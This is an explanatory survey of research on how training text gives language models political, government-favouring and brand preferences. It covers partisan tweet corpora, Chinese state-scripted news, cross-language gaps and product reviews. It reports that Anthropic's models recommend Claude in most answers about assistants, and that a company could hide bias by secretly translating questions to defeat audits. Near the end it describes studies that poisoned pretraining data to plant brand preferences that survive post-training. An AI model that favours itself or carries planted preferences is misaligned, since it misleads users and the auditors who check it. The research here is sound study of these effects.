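A direct test would train one copy of a model on editorials and another on news reports of the same events. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but the data for one exists. Liu and colleagues grouped their articles into about a million stories by looking for similar wording and shared names in articles published within three days of each other. An experimenter could pick out the opinion pieces in each group, then train one copy on those and the other on an equal amount of reporting from the same outlets. If the editorials shifted the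 model's politics more, that would be good evidence that opinion writing has an effect beyond that of the news it comments on.

The news reports might well shift the model's politics too. When Trump tested positive for COVID-19, the left-leaning site Daily Kos accused him of lying about when he had received the result. The Washington Times, a right-leaning newspaper, reported that he had thanked his supporters and said he was doing very well. The Washington Times article contains hardly any evaluation by its author, but its choice of facts still favours Trump.

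### One party's tweets

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, had already run a simpler experiment in which nearly all of each model's new training text came from one side. They identified Republican and Democratic Twitter users by the politicians they followed, collected about 4.8 million tweets from each group, and trained one copy of GPT-2 on each set. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's top three were "liar" at 3.0%, "joke" at 2.7% and "hero" at 2.1%.

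They then had each model complete sentences about 30 public figures and social groups, such as Joe Biden, labor unions and big business. A separate program rated the completions as positive, neutral or negative. They used these ratings to predict whether Democrats or Republicans had rated each figure or group more warmly in a national survey from April 2020. With the best prompt, the two models' predictions were right 97% of the time. Answering "Democrats" every time would have been right 70% of the time.

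These models voiced partisan stances by default, since no prompt asked for a Democrat's or a Republican's view. This is unsurprising, because each model had been trained on a single party's tweets. Some of this was copying. With one common prompt, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in the training tweets. Averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mentioned each name gave the right answer 28 times out of 30.

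A version of GPT-3 without any training on these tweets also got 28 out of 30 when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". Ordinary pretraining, which mixes both sides' text, had evidently taught it to reproduce both parties' attitudes. But when Jiang and colleagues trained a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and used the same openings, its accuracy was between 38% and 55%, lower than the original GPT-2's.

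They suspect that the two sides' sentiments cancelled out. A single tweet may also be too short to reveal much about its author. Each article in Andreas's toy encyclopedia contained ten statements by one author, which was enough for the network to infer what type of author wrote it.

### Pushing newer models to one side

Of the later studies with larger models, *Modular Pluralism* (2024) comes closest to repeating the 2023 experiment. It uses the same six corpora to train versions of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Comments from these versions helped ChatGPT predict how supporters of different parties answer survey questions, raising its accuracy from 45.7% to 54.0%. This suggests that the versions had learned to express different viewpoints, but it doesn't measure their political lean.

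Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, used text that was much closer to pure opinion writing. He trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on material from left-leaning magazines such as The Atlantic and books by left-leaning authors, and another on National Review, The American Conservative and books by writers such as Thomas Sowell. Each corpus had only about 7 million tokens, yet the two models moved in the intended directions on various political tests. However, he also trained each model on answers to political questions that GPT-3.5 had written to match that model's intended leaning, and these might account for most of the effect.

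Some evidence suggests that it does. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. Training on unstructured posts did little to change a model's position on the Political Compass. The shift was clearer when they used a larger model to write an instruction for each post, so that the training text looked like a user's request followed by a partisan reply. The plain posts may have taught the model little about politics, or may have taught it how to write posts without changing how it answers questions.

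Agiza and colleagues also used preference training, which differs more sharply from pretraining. Each example has a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In one example from the right-leaning set, the preferred answer described the harm done by President Biden's policies and the rejected answer described their benefits. The training software reduces the quantity

−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, Δ₋ is the same for the rejected answer, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. When both answers cover the same points at similar length, stance is nearly all that separates them, so stance is what the training changes.

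Predicting the next word of a partisan article teaches a stance much less directly than preference training does. Most of the improvement in prediction comes from learning grammar, names and subject matter, and the author's attitude is one clue among many. A corpus also contains other articles for which the opposite prediction is better. Preference training therefore shows that a developer can deliberately give a model a political lean with a few thousand examples, but it is weak evidence that models acquire one from opinion writing in pretraining. Preference training may mostly make a model more likely to use a voice it already had.

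Some tuning isn't meant to change a model's default politics. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, trained Llama 3 8B on 100,000 comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament. Every prompt named a party, the preferred answer came from one of its candidates, and the rejected answer came from a candidate of another party. When asked about equal opportunities in education, ChatGPT had given nearly the same progressive answer for every party. The tuned model's answers differed much more from party to party, and human judges preferred them in about 60% of comparisons. The model had become better at voicing each party's views on request, but these results don't show how it would answer when no party was named.

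A political lean learned in tuning extends beyond the training text. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used preference training to teach Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Phi 3.5 to agree or disagree with statements from English-language party manifestos. They then tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from European voting guides. The answers shifted by similar amounts in all five languages, so the models had learned more than English phrases.

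However, the questionnaire closely resembled the training task. When Weeber and colleagues asked for short opinionated summaries instead, the models tuned to the right wrote less left-leaning text than the original models, but almost all of the models still leaned left.

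## Does government-scripted news make models more favourable to governments?

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some news stories and orders both party and commercial newspapers to print them. These articles have a clearer origin than the mixture of reports and columns in the American news corpora, so researchers can compare them with the ordinary articles that the same press publishes.

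Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and five colleagues combined six smaller studies in the CSMaP study, published in *Nature* in 2026. In the first two, they searched training data for Chinese state text. In the third, they trained a model on such text. In the last three, they compared commercial models' answers in different languages.

### Official text in web corpora

The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both collections state-coordinated media. They then looked for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl.

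To detect copying, the researchers scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences the two shared, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of these pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. This was roughly 12 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia by the same method. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

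Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Others came from sites such as a machinery manufacturer's. Most shared a few passages with an official article rather than reprinting it. The researchers attribute this mainly to standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every state outlet would therefore still collect most of this text.

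In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media in many more languages. They found 118 million articles from state outlets in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2, by matching web addresses rather than wording. Their definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded which outlets a government controls.

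| Language | Share of pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media are most prominent in languages with little other text online. The Uyghur part of FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 pages, so its 17.8% state-media share amounts to fewer than 30,000 articles. The database behind the labels also classes Radio Free Asia, which belongs to an American government agency, as state-controlled, so the 17.8% doesn't measure the Chinese government's share.

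The Chinese figure of 0.2% is compatible with CulturaX's much larger 1.64%. If only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from official or news sites, those documents made up about 0.2% of the corpus. The corpora and lists of sites differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the match suggests that counts by web address can miss most of the official wording in a corpus.

State media supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. From 2013 to 2025, controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of English pages to about 0.18%, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Controlled outlets' share of state media pages therefore rose from 39% to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump in that share mostly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers.

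### Slogans that commercial models can finish

The CSMaP researchers next looked for traces of official text in commercial models, whose training data is secret. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether its continuation nearly matched the rest. Five GPT and Claude models, the newest from 2024, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Several of these were strings of party slogans, such as an appeal to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses".

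The models completed official phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The official phrases were no easier to guess, since in CulturaX they had more possible endings than the common phrases, many of which were website disclaimers.

This is good evidence that commercial models trained on official wording, though not necessarily on the original articles. It says little about their attitudes.

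### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the most important for the question of absorbed stances, because the researchers controlled the training text. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies further pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
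- random web pages from CulturaX, matched only by length, after removing pages that resembled state-coordinated media

Each copy trained on up to 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They then taught every version to answer questions, using the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. They trained the original Llama 2 on these instructions too, so that the only difference between it and the copies was the Chinese text.

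Next, they asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same question and picked the one more favourable to China. A further-trained version's win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o picked its answer, so 50% would mean no change.

After only 6,400 scripted examples, the win rate was almost 80%. Each example had at most 512 tokens, for a total of at most 3.3 million, which is very little by pretraining standards. Unscripted news and random web text also pushed win rates above 50%, but less than scripted news did. With 144 questions, the margin of error on a win rate of 80% is about 6.5 percentage points, and probably somewhat more because the researchers made the questions from 19 templates and many are close variants.

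A win rate shows how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much. CSMaP gives a few full answers, including these to the question "Is China an autocracy?":

| Further pretraining | Answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| None | China is autocratic, and the central government holds the power |
| Random web text | China is autocratic, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | China isn't autocratic but a socialist state with a hybrid system |
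| Scripted news | China isn't autocratic but a democracy, and its socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

Here both kinds of state-controlled news reversed the original model's answer, and scripted news reversed it more emphatically. The models ranked differently in favourability when the researchers asked whether China's local elections are fair. The version trained on unscripted news called them fair but added that candidates need government approval. The version trained on random web text praised them without reservation and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system. Individual answers are evidently noisy, so the win rates are better evidence than any single example.

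Several further checks support the main result. When GPT-4o rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, scripted news again produced the largest rise in favourable answers about China. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training hadn't simply made the model more positive about every government. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

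### What the matched news rules out

The comparison with unscripted articles makes it unlikely that Chinese newspaper articles in general would have had the same effect. The two sets share a language, a genre, a period and a mix of broad topics, and both come from a press under state control. The scripted articles must contain something more that makes a model favourable to the government.

The effect could come from the scripted articles' stance or from their facts. The topic categories used to pair articles were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so a scripted article on a successful anti-poverty programme might have been paired with an unscripted one about a factory closing. Training on articles like the first would expose a model to more good news about the government, even if neither article praised it.

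Repeated phrasing may also explain the effect. The researchers suggest that institutions influence models most when they repeat key ideas in the same words. The answer about "people's democracy" may show that the model had learned to use a stock phrase after the word "China", rather than to approve of China's government in general.

In political news, wording, fact and stance can be hard to separate. Li and colleagues quote Russian state media saying that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, and Ukrainian state media saying that Russia "annexed" it. Both verbs refer to Russia taking control of the peninsula in 2014, but each also implies a judgement about whether Russia had the right to do so.

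The effect also varied with the language of the questions. It was strong in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and weaker in Korean. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones. This variation suggests that much of what the model learned was tied to particular words and characters. If it had acquired one overall opinion of the Chinese government, its answers should have shifted about equally in every language, as they did in Weeber and colleagues' experiment with party manifestos.

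All three sets of documents came largely from an internet that the Chinese state censors, so the experiment lacks a comparison with uncensored Chinese-language news. Training a fourth copy of the model on Taiwanese newspapers, converted to simplified characters, would show how much of the shift comes from Chinese-language news in general. If that copy became more critical of Beijing, the case for an absorbed stance would be much stronger.

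The experiment probably also overstates the effect on commercial models. Llama 2 had seen so little Chinese that a few million tokens could dominate how it wrote the language. The researchers chose it partly because it had seen almost no Chinese state media. The scripted news also came late in training, and models tend to retain recent text better than older text. When the researchers translated the question-answering instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had less effect. Companies post-train their assistants in many languages, which could weaken the effect in the same way.

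### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese state media influence commercial models mainly through Chinese text, those models should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the CSMaP researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language to hide which language each had come from, then asked nine research assistants to pick the more favourable answer. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

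The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was larger in the more capable model from each company, whereas one would expect it to be smaller if it were a side effect of poor Chinese. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

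Most of these questions were blunt, such as whether a given leader is a dictator, and ordinary users may ask about politics differently. The fifth study used 822 real prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model tested was again more favourable in Chinese.

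They also estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. In 29 of a sample of 98 such prompts, users wanted information or an opinion, as in "How do you evaluate Li Keqiang?" (a former premier). In another 46, users asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. In those cases, a favourable slant could end up in text that the user passes on to other people.

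The prompts don't ask for a favourable stance, so these models express one by default. But the default depends on the language, and a model that praises a leader in Chinese and criticizes the same leader in English doesn't hold one consistent position. One simple explanation, based on the formula for defaults from the first section, is that a question in Chinese raises the weight on the kinds of text that Chinese websites publish, which is more favourable to the government.

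### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so the sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media are a likely source of a model's training text in that language. This rule excludes Spanish and Arabic but keeps Turkish, Vietnamese and Swedish. The researchers asked models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

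Questions asked in a country's own language drew answers more favourable to its government, and the effect was stronger where the press was less free. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that for countries with the least free media, Claude 3 Sonnet's answer in the national language was the more favourable one 75% of the time. For countries with the freest media, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference.

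The researchers have since repeated three of the six studies on models that were current when the paper came out, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the home-language advantage across 38 countries (the original 37 plus China). The pattern has therefore held through about two years of changes in how companies train their models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* shows that the advantage also falls as press freedom rises for GPT-5.5 alone. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, every newer commercial model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

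The old and new numbers aren't strictly comparable. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the replication left out questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the original study kept them. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%. The questions DeepSeek refused may well be the most sensitive ones.

Messing also found that the newer models complete official phrases much more often than the older ones. Larger models generally memorize more, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies are using more state media. The test also changed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and received different instructions.

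### Other explanations for the gap

The CSMaP researchers concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, some "possibly more benign", but argue that the influence of state-controlled media best explains all six together.

Ordinary cultural differences, the most obvious alternative explanation, don't seem to account for the results. If people simply wrote more warmly about their own country in their own language, whatever their government did, the effect should appear in Danish and Finnish too. But in the freest countries, the researchers found that using the home language made answers almost no more favourable, or slightly less so. Models also don't simply write more positively in certain languages. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of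 less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China.

English is an imperfect baseline because, if English-language media are unusually harsh about authoritarian governments, a neutral answer in Vietnamese would look favourable by comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern held for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet, which did not follow it when Chinese was the comparison language.

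A harder problem is that press freedom correlates with many other things, such as wealth and the size of a country's internet. Models might give odd results in small languages just because they handle those languages badly. But Estonian and Icelandic are also small languages, and the press in Estonia and Iceland is fairly free, so poor command of a language can't fully explain the results.

Even if low press freedom is the cause, scripted news may not be the main route. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, emphasises what governments keep out of the news. Where the law forbids criticism of the government, the training data contain less of it, and a model could learn a favourable view of the government from articles that never praise it. India, for example, is in the least free group, but in Li and colleagues' count, state media supply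 only 0.2% of Hindi web pages, most of them from independent outlets. (India's own state media are mainly radio and television.) The 37-country comparison is therefore better evidence for an effect of media control in general than for an effect of scripted news.

Live web search can also make a model's answers differ between languages, without any training. Li and colleagues asked four models, in the claimants' languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When they supplied articles from a claimant's state media with the question, the answers moved toward that country's claim. English-language articles written for foreigners had the strongest effect. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but also made them agree less often with Wikipedia.

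Post-training is harder to rule out, because companies reveal so little about it. A developer's home country seems to matter. Loaiza (2025) found that five of six models rated press freedom in their developers' own countries more favourably than their ratings of other countries would predict. The effect might be strong in DeepSeek's models. In the CSMaP study, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. Messing compared nine models and found that R1's successor, V4 Pro, was the most favourable to China in both languages. Chinese regulation of AI companies could explain these results, as could a corpus with more Chinese text.

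In American models, by contrast, the favourable stance appears mostly when the question is in Chinese. It is unlikely that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all trained their assistants to flatter Xi Jinping in one language only, since none of them has an obvious reason to. They may, however, have put more work into making English answers balanced, leaving the Chinese ones closer to what pretraining produced. Post-training would then help explain the size of the gap between languages, but the favourable stance would still come from the pretraining text.

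The researchers point out that a company could also close the gap between languages by secretly translating every question into English before answering it. Any effect that state media had on the English answers would remain, but this kind of audit could no longer detect it.

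## Do product and culture reviews pass on their likes and dislikes?

Facts and stance are easier to separate in reviews than in political news. Each review evaluates a named thing, and many include a star rating that expresses the stance as a number. Reviewers of the same kettle mostly agree on the facts, such as its 1.7-litre capacity, but disagree about whether it is good. Developers also have a reason to keep reviews in training data, because reviews were part of the opinion text that raised benchmark scores in Myntti and colleagues' experiment.

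### One number for the reviewer's attitude

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a neural network at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon reviews. Its only task was to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte). The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units, and one of these tracked whether the review was positive or negative. A simple cut-off on that unit sorted IMDb film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%.

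The researchers then held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated reviews. It produced lines like "Best hammock ever!" at the positive setting and complaints about broken products and wasted money at the negative setting.

So the network represented the reviewer's attitude as a variable, but the unit tracks the attitude of the review in progress, whatever the product. This is good evidence that the network could detect and generate both attitudes, but no evidence that it favoured hammocks. The published samples don't show a default attitude either, because they all come from runs with the unit fixed. The one hint of a default is that the negative samples sometimes included positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the corpus, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

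### Well reviewed or just well known?

Current assistants have default preferences among products. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and culture, while DeepSeek was more balanced. However, a model might favour an American brand because reviewers like it, or only because English text mentions it so often. Frequent mentions in news and adverts could create that preference even if the model had read no reviews.

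Models learn how often text mentions things. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, products and other entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. The models then judged which of two entities was more popular. For products, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the counts. But popularity is a fact, and a model can identify a brand as popular without recommending it.

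Being known helps a brand when a model has no other way to tell products apart. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description. One brand was real and nine were invented. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But this preference was weak. Chu and Hou estimate that the models would choose an invented brand half the time if its rating were 0.075 stars higher. The experiment can't separate the effect of fame from that of good reviews, because a brand like CeraVe has both. Using a famous brand with terrible reviews would have made it a better test.

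*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) did separate the two, although its models read the reviews in the prompt and did not train on them. In each of 24 shopping tasks, the listed prices and specifications made one product the correct choice. The added reviews discussed only irrelevant matters such as packaging. Being mentioned in reviews affected the choices of five open models far more than the verdict did. Reviews of the inferior product made the models more likely to choose it, by 19.2 percentage points when the reviews were positive and 17.1 points when they were negative.

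Something similar may happen in post-training. Developers often use reward models, which score answers, to decide what an assistant should learn to say. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. All ten models showed this pattern for a question about the "best" thing, and seven showed it for a question about the "worst". The effect remained after controlling for how positive the words were.

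### Restaurants and films

Two studies of real preferences compare fame with ratings directly, and they seem to disagree. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked models to recommend restaurants in American cities and looked up those restaurants on Google Maps. They compared them with a random sample of restaurants from city inspection lists. The random sample averaged 4.42 stars, with a median of 357 reviews.

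| Model | Median number of reviews, relative to the sample | Average rating, relative to the sample | Shift in reviews (standard deviations) | Shift in rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no web search | 5.3 times | +0.07 stars | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no web search | 3.6 times | +0.10 stars | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with web search | 2.9 times | +0.11 stars | 0.93 | 0.35 |

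The recommended restaurants were much more heavily reviewed than the typical one but hardly better rated.

With films, ratings mattered more than popularity. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models each make 20,000 choices between two films from a set of 200. The models preferred films that critics admire but few people have seen over box-office hits without critical acclaim in 66% to 88% of these pairings, although the hits typically had about 12 times as many votes on IMDb.

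Jee and Shaw used a regression to estimate how much a film's vote count and average user rating each contributed to the models' preference for it. The coefficients were 0.094 for the logarithm of votes and 0.714 for the rating. Because these are in different units, they are easier to compare using the gap between the typical hit and the typical critics' film. The hit's extra votes add about 0.23 standard deviations of preference if the logarithms are natural, and the critics' film's higher rating (7.81 against 6.98) adds about 0.59.

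The difference between the studies may come from their questions. When someone asks for a restaurant, the model has to come up with names, and it most easily produces those that appear most often in its training text. Jee and Shaw supplied both titles, so the model only had to choose between them. Perhaps fame determines which names a model produces, and reputation has more influence once the model is given the options.

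Even the film result doesn't show that reviews were the source. IMDb ratings are a stand-in for what the training data contained about each film, and well-rated films also win awards and appear on university syllabuses. Jee and Shaw leave open whether the preference comes from critics' writing in pretraining, from the people who judged answers in post-training, or from both. The preference also depended on the question. When they asked four of the models what to recommend to a general audience, the rankings correlated at only about 0.3 with those from questions about the model's own preference.

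A better study would compare a model's ratings of particular products or films with the sentiment about the same items in its training data. Nobody seems to have published such a study, although OLMo's open corpus makes one possible.

### From Nike to Brooks

The wording of the question also affects which brands models name. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a running shoe brand, and the most common answer was Nike. When he asked them to recommend one and then say which they would pick, the most common answer was Brooks. The top brand changed between the two wordings in 26 of 42 categories, usually from a market leader to a smaller or more specialist brand. These preferences seem to come from training rather than from web searches. Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for all 42 recommendations and never used it.

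Parikh traced the change through the training of three open models, starting with the base versions. After "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", the base version of Tulu 3 continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. Pretraining had therefore already linked Firefox to recommendations and Chrome to fame. This would be expected if the word "recommend" makes the model draw more on genres such as reviews and advice forums, where enthusiasts write, but Parikh didn't check which documents were responsible.

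Post-training strengthened the preference. Parikh gave each version of the models a short list and measured how often it favoured the brand that most models pick over the one they name. Base models did so 54% to 63% of the time, and training on example answers changed this little. Preference training then raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points. (For the smallest OLMo model, the brands it actually wrote didn't shift until a later stage.)

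Models can't have learned this directly from the preference data, because it contains almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo 3, Parikh found only three in which the preferred answer recommended the brand that models tend to pick. The same training also changed other choices. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model and 67% after preference training, with most of the increase coming from ketchup. Parikh suspects that these preferences came from the models used to judge the answers. There is some evidence for this in Tulu, whose choices moved 8 points towards the brands recommended by its judge, GPT-4o.

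Reviews could still be the source of the judges' taste, but they can't explain every default preference. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Anthropic's training data is unlikely to have enough extra good reviews of Claude to explain that gap.

### Five stars for an unknown product

Reviews might also teach a model to be positive about products in general, without teaching it to favor any particular one. Online ratings cluster at five stars, so a model that has learned what an average review looks like will praise even a product absent from its training data.

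Suppose 90% of the reviews in a corpus come from easy-going reviewers and 10% from exacting ones. The first two rows of this table show how often each group gives each rating. The figures are invented, but they produce a skew like the one in the Amazon corpus.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going reviewers | 8% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 65% | 4.25 |
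| Exacting reviewers | 20% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 2.65 |
| Prompt names no reviewer | 9.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% | 15.5% | 59.0% | 4.09 |
| Prompt names a harsh critic | 18.8% | 22.9% | 27.8% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 2.81 |

If w is the weight that the model gives to exacting reviewers, the expected rating is

E[stars | prompt] = w × 2.65 + (1 − w) × 4.25

With no reviewer named, w is 0.1, the share in the corpus, and the expected rating is 4.09. If the prompt asks for a review by a critic known for being hard to please, w might rise to 0.9, and the expected rating falls to 2.81, even though the model has learned nothing new about the product. The difference would be larger if the model always gave the most likely rating, because every unknown product would get five stars by default and three from the critic.

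This kind of generosity doesn't favour one unknown kettle over another, but it can mislead a user who takes four stars as high praise, since the typical restaurant in Ibrahim and Zaki's sample had 4.42.

However, models may give high ratings for other reasons. *GUIDE* (2025) compared human and language model ratings of research papers. The human average was 5.13, but general-purpose models such as GPT-4o-mini often gave scores between 6.5 and 7, and their scores varied much less. A model that had only learned the average paper review should have scored papers about as low as the human reviewers did. Post-training may have taught assistants to be encouraging, or they may carry over habits from more positive kinds of review.

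### An experiment with invented products

The best evidence that text can pass on a preference comes from studies that planted one. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added a small amount of text favouring one brand over a rival to the pretraining data of small models. The added text made base models about 20 percentage points more likely to favour that brand. After the models were trained on example answers, the shift was about 7 points in the smallest model and less than 3 in the two largest. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, that planted product preferences can measurably survive post-training. They chose the favoured products at random, so real differences in quality can't explain the result.

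These texts were not reviews, and many gave reasons for the preference, such as a claim that one make of car is more comfortable on rough roads. A model could have learned the claim and inferred the preference from it. No published study seems to isolate the verdicts in reviews as the cause of a model's preferences.

An experiment could test this with invented products. The researchers would write a fact sheet for each product and generate reviews that all state the same facts but differ in their verdicts. For example, one reviewer would call a pair of headphones' nine hours of battery life plenty, and another would call it a disappointment. The researchers would randomly assign each product either praise or criticism, and either many reviews or few. They would also train a second copy of the model on the same products with the verdicts swapped, in case some product names are more appealing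 than others.

The reviews would be synthetic, but this probably wouldn't ruin the experiment. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B rated many synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them changed its beliefs anyway.

After training, the researchers would check that both copies know the facts and can write for or against each product on request. Then they would ask for recommendations without mentioning reviews. If R is how often the model recommends a product, two differences matter:

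Effect of the verdict = R(many, praised) − R(many, criticised)

Effect of mentions = ½[R(many, praised) + R(many, criticised)] − ½[R(few, praised) + R(few, criticised)]

Suppose the model recommends heavily reviewed products 30% of the time if reviewers praised them and 20% if they criticised them, and rarely reviewed products 10% of the time either way. Among heavily reviewed products, praise rather than criticism then raises the recommendation rate by 10 percentage points, while being heavily reviewed raises it by 15 points on average. Running the test before and after post-training would show how much of each effect reaches users.

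Even a large effect of the verdict would need careful interpretation, because a verdict is also evidence about the product. If hundreds of buyers dislike a pair of headphones, something is probably wrong with them that the fact sheet leaves out, so it may be sensible for a model to stop recommending them. Verdicts on pure taste would avoid most of this problem. Suppose one copy of a model trains on reviews that praise a kettle's green enamel and another trains on reviews that criticise it. The copies have absorbed an attitude if, when a user asks only what the kettle looks like, the first calls the colour charming and the second calls it garish.

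## Do models lean politically before post-training?

Experiments show that adding text to a model's training can give it a stance, but they don't show where existing assistants got their political leans. Most assistants lean left when they answer political questionnaires, and researchers disagree about when in training the lean appears. If base models already have it, the pretraining corpus is the likely source. If it appears only in post-training, the example answers and preference judgments used there are likelier sources, and opinion writing on the web may matter less than its volume suggests. The natural test is to ask a base model and the assistant its developer made from it the same questions.

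### Near the centre before, near strong Democrats after

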